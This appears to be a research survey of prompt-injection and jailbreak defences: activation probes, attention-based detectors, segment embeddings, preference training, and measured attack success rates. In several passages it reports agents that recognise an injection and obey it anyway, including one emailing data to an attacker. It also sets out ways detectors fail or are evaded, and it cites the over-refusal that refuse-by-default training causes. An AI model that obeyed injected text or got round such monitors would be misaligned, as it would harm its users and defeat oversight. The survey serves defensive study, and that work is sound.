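*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The researchers gave a model 10,000 clean documents and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, all without the user's task, and trained a linear probe at the layer that best separated the two groups. The probe is therefore trained to detect an instruction in text that should contain only data. On their benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean documents and missed 1.4% of injections on average, and took about 0.03 seconds per document. It can also flag instructions that belong in a document, such as the steps of a recipe.

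*Attention diversion* uses the attention weights instead. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that under attack, some heads at the last token attend less to the user's instruction and more to the injected one. In their public code, a head's focus is

focus = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instruction and 10% to the document, its focus is 0.75. If an injection swaps these shares, the focus falls to 0.25. To find the useful heads, Hung and colleagues compared 30 random sentences with the same sentences followed by a stock attack. They kept a head only if its average focus on clean sentences, minus four standard deviations, exceeded its average under attack plus four standard deviations. The detector averages the focus of these heads and flags the prompt when the average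 is too low.

*Role projections* use the role probes described earlier to measure how strongly the model represents untrusted text as coming from, say, the system.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained *exposure probes* to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using the agent's activation just before each turn. They tested eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. On tasks, attacks and system prompts that the probes had never seen, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test data. A probe on the small Qwen3-8B also worked on conversations that other models had produced, so a company might use a small open model to monitor a closed one.

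The *Jacobian lens*, from Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, translates a vector from the middle of the network into words. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. The lens averages this matrix over many prompts to capture how a middle-layer vector usually affects the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by the averaged matrix and then applying the unembedding matrix produces a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say later. In one case, the lens produced words about prompt injection while Claude Opus 4.5 read suspicious search results, although the model's answer never mentioned an injection.

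### Which attacks does each signal detect?

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey tested all five signals on the same prompts, using Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each prompt contained a task, such as summarising a document, and then the document. For each model, 2,000 documents contained attacks and 1,000 harmless ones served as controls. Language models judged whether each response did what the attacker wanted. It did so 800 times for Qwen and 569 times for Gemma. The table shows the AUROC for separating successful and failed attacks from the same harmless documents:

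| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token probe (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention diversion | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role projection | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

Attention diversion was best at detecting attacks that worked, and PIShield was best at detecting those that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong signal that it is present or recognized, but is easy for the model to reject. Attention diversion comes closer to measuring obedience, because it measures how much the untrusted text contributes as the model begins its response.

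That is plausible, but the successful and failed attacks also differed in wording. To get more successes, the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with versions that ended in an extra line presenting the injected command as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector that responded only to the extra line would appear to detect success. On Qwen, they made up only 53 of the 800 successful attacks, but the pattern was much the same, so the extra line can't be the whole explanation.

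Separating successful attacks from harmless documents is also easier than predicting which attacks will succeed. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, a 2026 study in which a detector trained to recognize the presence of an attack separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly. The same detector had an AUROC of only 0.707 at ranking successful attacks above failed ones, while a probe trained on whether attacks succeeded reached 0.953.

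Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, adapted the methods to fit one prompt format. They gave PIShield the user's task along with the document. They applied the exposure probe, originally trained on agents' conversations, to single prompts. Their role projection measured resemblance to system text, whereas the original studies of attacks measured resemblance to the user or to reasoning. They turned the Jacobian lens into a trained classifier that used part of the model's response, so it couldn't block an attack before the model started writing. The table therefore compares five adaptations on two mid-sized models and doesn't rank the original detectors.

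Attention diversion did much worse in longer agent tasks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on five small models. It averaged 0.97 on short injections but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where attacks sit inside long, structured tool outputs. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo attack was present. Hung and colleagues had assumed the opposite, and their selection rule discards all such heads.

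Kawasaki and Lee therefore gave every head a weight, positive or negative, based on how well it separated attacks from clean data in training. This raised the average on AgentDojo to 0.94 when they trained on AgentDojo itself, but only to 0.62–0.65 when they trained on other data. These figures are rough because they had just 51 AgentDojo samples. In their implementation, reading the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, though more careful code could reduce this. The security company HiddenLayer sponsored the work.

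### Models that name the risk and act anyway

Dong and colleagues examined what Qwen3-8B did after its activations had revealed an injection. They took 634 turns in which an injection was present and the probe had flagged it, and had GPT-5.4 read the model's reasoning and its next action:

| What the model did | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Recognised the risk but didn't respond defensively | 47.0% |
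| Didn't mention the risk | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 22.1% |

The first row includes turns in which the model carried out or prepared the attacker's task, though not all of them ended in a successful attack. When the model recognised the risk and acted safely, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time. These turns accounted for fewer than half of the eventual failures, so many attacks failed without any visible defence. The turns came from two of the hardest settings for one small model, and the percentages may be very different in other settings or models.

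Dong and colleagues think that models learn to represent injections in pretraining, but that later training doesn't reliably connect this knowledge to their actions. As evidence, they report that probes on the base versions of two Qwen models reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Zou and colleagues found no usable layer in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that instruction training matters. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures of success. Zou and colleagues counted errors, which depend on where the alarm threshold is set, while AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. It isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

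Dong and colleagues use the probe's signal to influence the model's actions. When the probe's score passes 0.5, software starts the model's reasoning with a few sentences saying that the model has just seen untrusted content and must not perform tasks that come from it. The software keeps doing this for the next three turns. This method works much like the forged-reasoning attacks, but it helps the defender.

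The table gives the results for three of the six models they tested. "Attacks" is the attack success rate in eight hard settings, and "tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, both in percent:

| Defence | Qwen3-8B, attacks | Qwen3-8B, tasks | gpt-oss-20b, attacks | gpt-oss-20b, tasks | Qwen3.5-27B, attacks | Qwen3.5-27B, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 70.6 | 34.6 | 92.4 |
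| Reminder in every tool result | 18.2 | 68.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 0.1 | 89.0 |
| Inserted reasoning, every turn | 3.6 | 54.3 | 7.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 82.4 |
| Inserted reasoning, when the probe fires | 2.9 | 69.1 | 7.0 | 66.8 | 0.0 | 89.7 |

The inserted reasoning sentences protect the model, and the probe keeps them out of harmless turns, where they would interfere with ordinary tasks. For Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder worked about as well and needs no access to activations. Some attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded even with the inserted sentences. In one, the model correctly identified the user's restaurant question and prepared an answer, but then emailed it to the attacker's address.

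### Length, position and dataset identity

A probe can score well without detecting anything malicious if the attacks in its test differ from the harmless examples in some simpler way. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model that reads web pages as screenshots. A probe separated pages with an attacker's banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and font. The probe separated these pages from clean ones equally well but couldn't distinguish the attacks from the gibberish (0.489). It was somewhat better at distinguishing attacks from harmless commands (0.718), so it may have picked up some meaning, but much of its near-perfect score came from detecting a banner with text on it.

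For injections in a page's code or in tool output, the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier without access to the content reached 1.000 using four numbers: the position of the step in the task, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and the difference in length from the clean version of the same prompt. The last number reveals which prompts are clean, because it is zero for all of them, but a detector in real use would have no clean version to compare. The perfect score means that success on this test is no evidence that a detector responds to an attack's content, though it doesn't prove that the probe relied on length. Li and colleagues also used only 20 test trajectories and one main model.

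A probe can also score well by recognizing which dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets. Several were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so a probe could learn that anything resembling an email from the Enron collection is harmless. With examples from every dataset in both training and testing, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the score dropped by 8 to 16.5 percentage points, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't remove the drop.

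Kawasaki and Lee found a larger drop. Last-layer probes on their five models averaged only 0.58 on benchmarks not used to train the probes. Dong's exposure probes seem to transfer much better. The probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks, and more training examples narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar settings. But Dong's harmless examples are turns whose latest tool result contains no injection. A harder test would replace the injection with a harmless instruction of the same length in the same place.

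Dong and colleagues also investigated what their probes were detecting. They inserted questions at the start of a model's reasoning, such as whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, and compared the model's answers with the probe's scores. Of 128 candidate explanations, "prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any of the eight models. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was the presence of a directive in a tool output, which a harmless document could also contain. For the three models that obeyed the fewest injections, the best matches concerned whether an injection was influencing what the model planned to do next. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the models resist attacks for this reason.

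### Fixed probes and moving representations

A probe's weights stay the same after training, but a prompt can move the activations it reads. Suppose a probe with weights w and constant b gives activation h the score w·h + b, and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. If a long conversation adds the same shift s to every activation, the new score is

w·(h + s) + b = (w·h + b) + w·s

Every score changes by the same amount, w·s. Suppose the probe flags scores above 0, an injection used to score 2 and a harmless document −2, and w·s is −3. The injection now scores −1 and the document −5. The probe still ranks them correctly, so its AUROC is still perfect, but it misses the injection. A high published AUROC therefore doesn't rule out this failure. A defender who knew w·s could correct it by moving the threshold.

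Other changes are harder to correct. If a prompt mixes the dimensions, as instructions did in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, the ranking can change. In Gemma, the factuality direction reversed on some topics during long conversations. Whether injection probes can reverse in the same way is unknown. Dong and colleagues used short agent runs, with a median of three or four turns by the agent.

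Attackers may also adapt to a defence in order to evade it. Those who did have got past many defences that did well on fixed tests, including twelve in a 2025 study that Fomin cites.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

Jailbreaks often keep a harmful goal and change only its presentation, for instance by turning a question about cheating in online exams into a film script. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to pull these two parts of a prompt's representation apart. They had GPT-4.1 write prompts that shared a goal but not a framing, and others that shared a framing but not a goal. A small network then learned to turn a language model's activation into two vectors, one for each part. Its training minimised three quantities:

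total loss = contrastive loss + λ₁ · overlap + λ₂ · reconstruction error

The contrastive loss falls when prompts with the same goal get similar goal vectors and prompts with different goals get different ones, and likewise for framing. The overlap is the average squared dot product of the two vectors, which is zero when they are at right angles. The reconstruction error penalizes information from the original activation that is missing from the two vectors combined. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

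To detect jailbreaks, Farzam and colleagues recorded the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts, then flagged any prompt whose framing was further from the usual pattern than 95% of harmless ones should be. This threshold would wrongly flag roughly one harmless prompt in 20, which is a lot for a busy service. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best version classified 94% of prompts correctly, compared with 66% for JBShield, an earlier detector. On Llama-3-8B, the same version got 76% and JBShield got 75%, while a simpler version that used the last layer got 82%. Training took a few hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

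The separation was far from complete. In Llama-3-8B, differences in framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal for 18%. The researchers didn't aim for full independence, since some goals fit only some framings, but a vector this mixed may respond to an unusual topic as well as an unusual framing. The small network also computes the separated vectors without changing the language model, which stays frozen and still answers from its original representation, where goal and framing are mixed.

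### Marking the source in every token

Role tags are separate tokens, so the model has to carry their information to the text they enclose. Two methods instead mark every token directly, before the first layer. *Instructional segment embeddings* (Wu et al., 2024) add a learned vector to each token's embedding, with a different vector for system text, user text and data. ASIDE (Zverev et al., 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged.

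Suppose the word "send" has the two-dimensional embedding (3, 1). One method adds a segment vector to each embedding, with different vectors for data and instructions. If the segment vector for data is (0, 2), "send" becomes (3, 3) in a document. ASIDE instead rotates the embeddings of words in a document by 90 degrees, so "send" becomes (−1, 3) there and stays (3, 1) in an instruction. The rotation preserves the lengths of the vectors and the distances between data tokens, so words in a document keep their relations to one another. It also adds no new parameters.

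Software applies the mark according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't forge it by imitating a tag or a style. But developers have to fine-tune the model to work with the marked embeddings, so customers of a closed model can't use the method. The software also needs the true source of every piece of text, which makes pasted documents as much of a problem here as for CaMeL's labels.

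Both teams reported better resistance to injections. The mark makes the source available at every token, which helps when the model would otherwise misidentify where text came from, but the model still has to learn to use it. Later layers could keep relying on style if style predicted the right answer throughout training. Even if the model clearly represented an invoice as data, the mark would not correct a false amount on it.

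### Training models to prefer the user's task

SecAlign, from Chen and colleagues, changes the weights through examples of good and bad behaviour. As Zou and colleagues describe it, every training prompt comes with one response that the defender wants and one that the defender doesn't. For a prompt with an injection, the first does the user's task and the second follows the attacker. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

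loss = −log σ(β · [change for the wanted response − change for the unwanted response])

Each "change" is the response's current log probability minus its log probability before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. At the start of training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the wanted response by 2 and lowers that of the unwanted one by 8. The bracket is then 2 − (−8) = 10, and the loss falls to 0.31.

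This formula has no term for the model's representations, so a model can reduce the loss either by learning who sent each instruction or by learning to ignore sentences that look like injected commands. The second approach would fail on an attack that doesn't look like a command, and SecAlign did poorly on the paired business emails.

Defenders can also make a model too cautious. *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that when developers train a model to refuse by default, its usefulness collapses under attack. An attacker who can't take control of such an agent could still stop it from working by placing an injection where the agent will read it.

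### How often recent models obey injections

Dong and colleagues measured how often their eight models obeyed injections on AgentDojo without the probe-triggered defence. They used six fixed attack templates in banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with four system prompts, two of which included safety reminders. All the models reasoned before acting. The rates cover only runs in which the agent came across the injection:

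| Model | Released | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 24.1% | 62.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 15.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | February 2026 | 3.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | February 2026 | 12.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 | 2.8% | 91.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 0.4% | 86.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 1.5% | 87.7% |

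The three newest models obeyed the fewest injections. The tiny Qwen3.5-2B had the fourth-lowest rate, perhaps partly because it has limited ability to carry out any task, the user's or the attacker's. The Kimi-K3 figures come from about a quarter of the settings, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. An average can also hide a serious weakness. For example, Qwen3-8B obeyed 63.4% of injections in the messaging tasks and 1.0% in the office tasks.

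These rates are for single attempts, using attacks the researchers had fixed in advance. If each attempt on GLM-5.2 had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are much easier to attack than others, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks also succeeded far more often with 100 attempts than with one.
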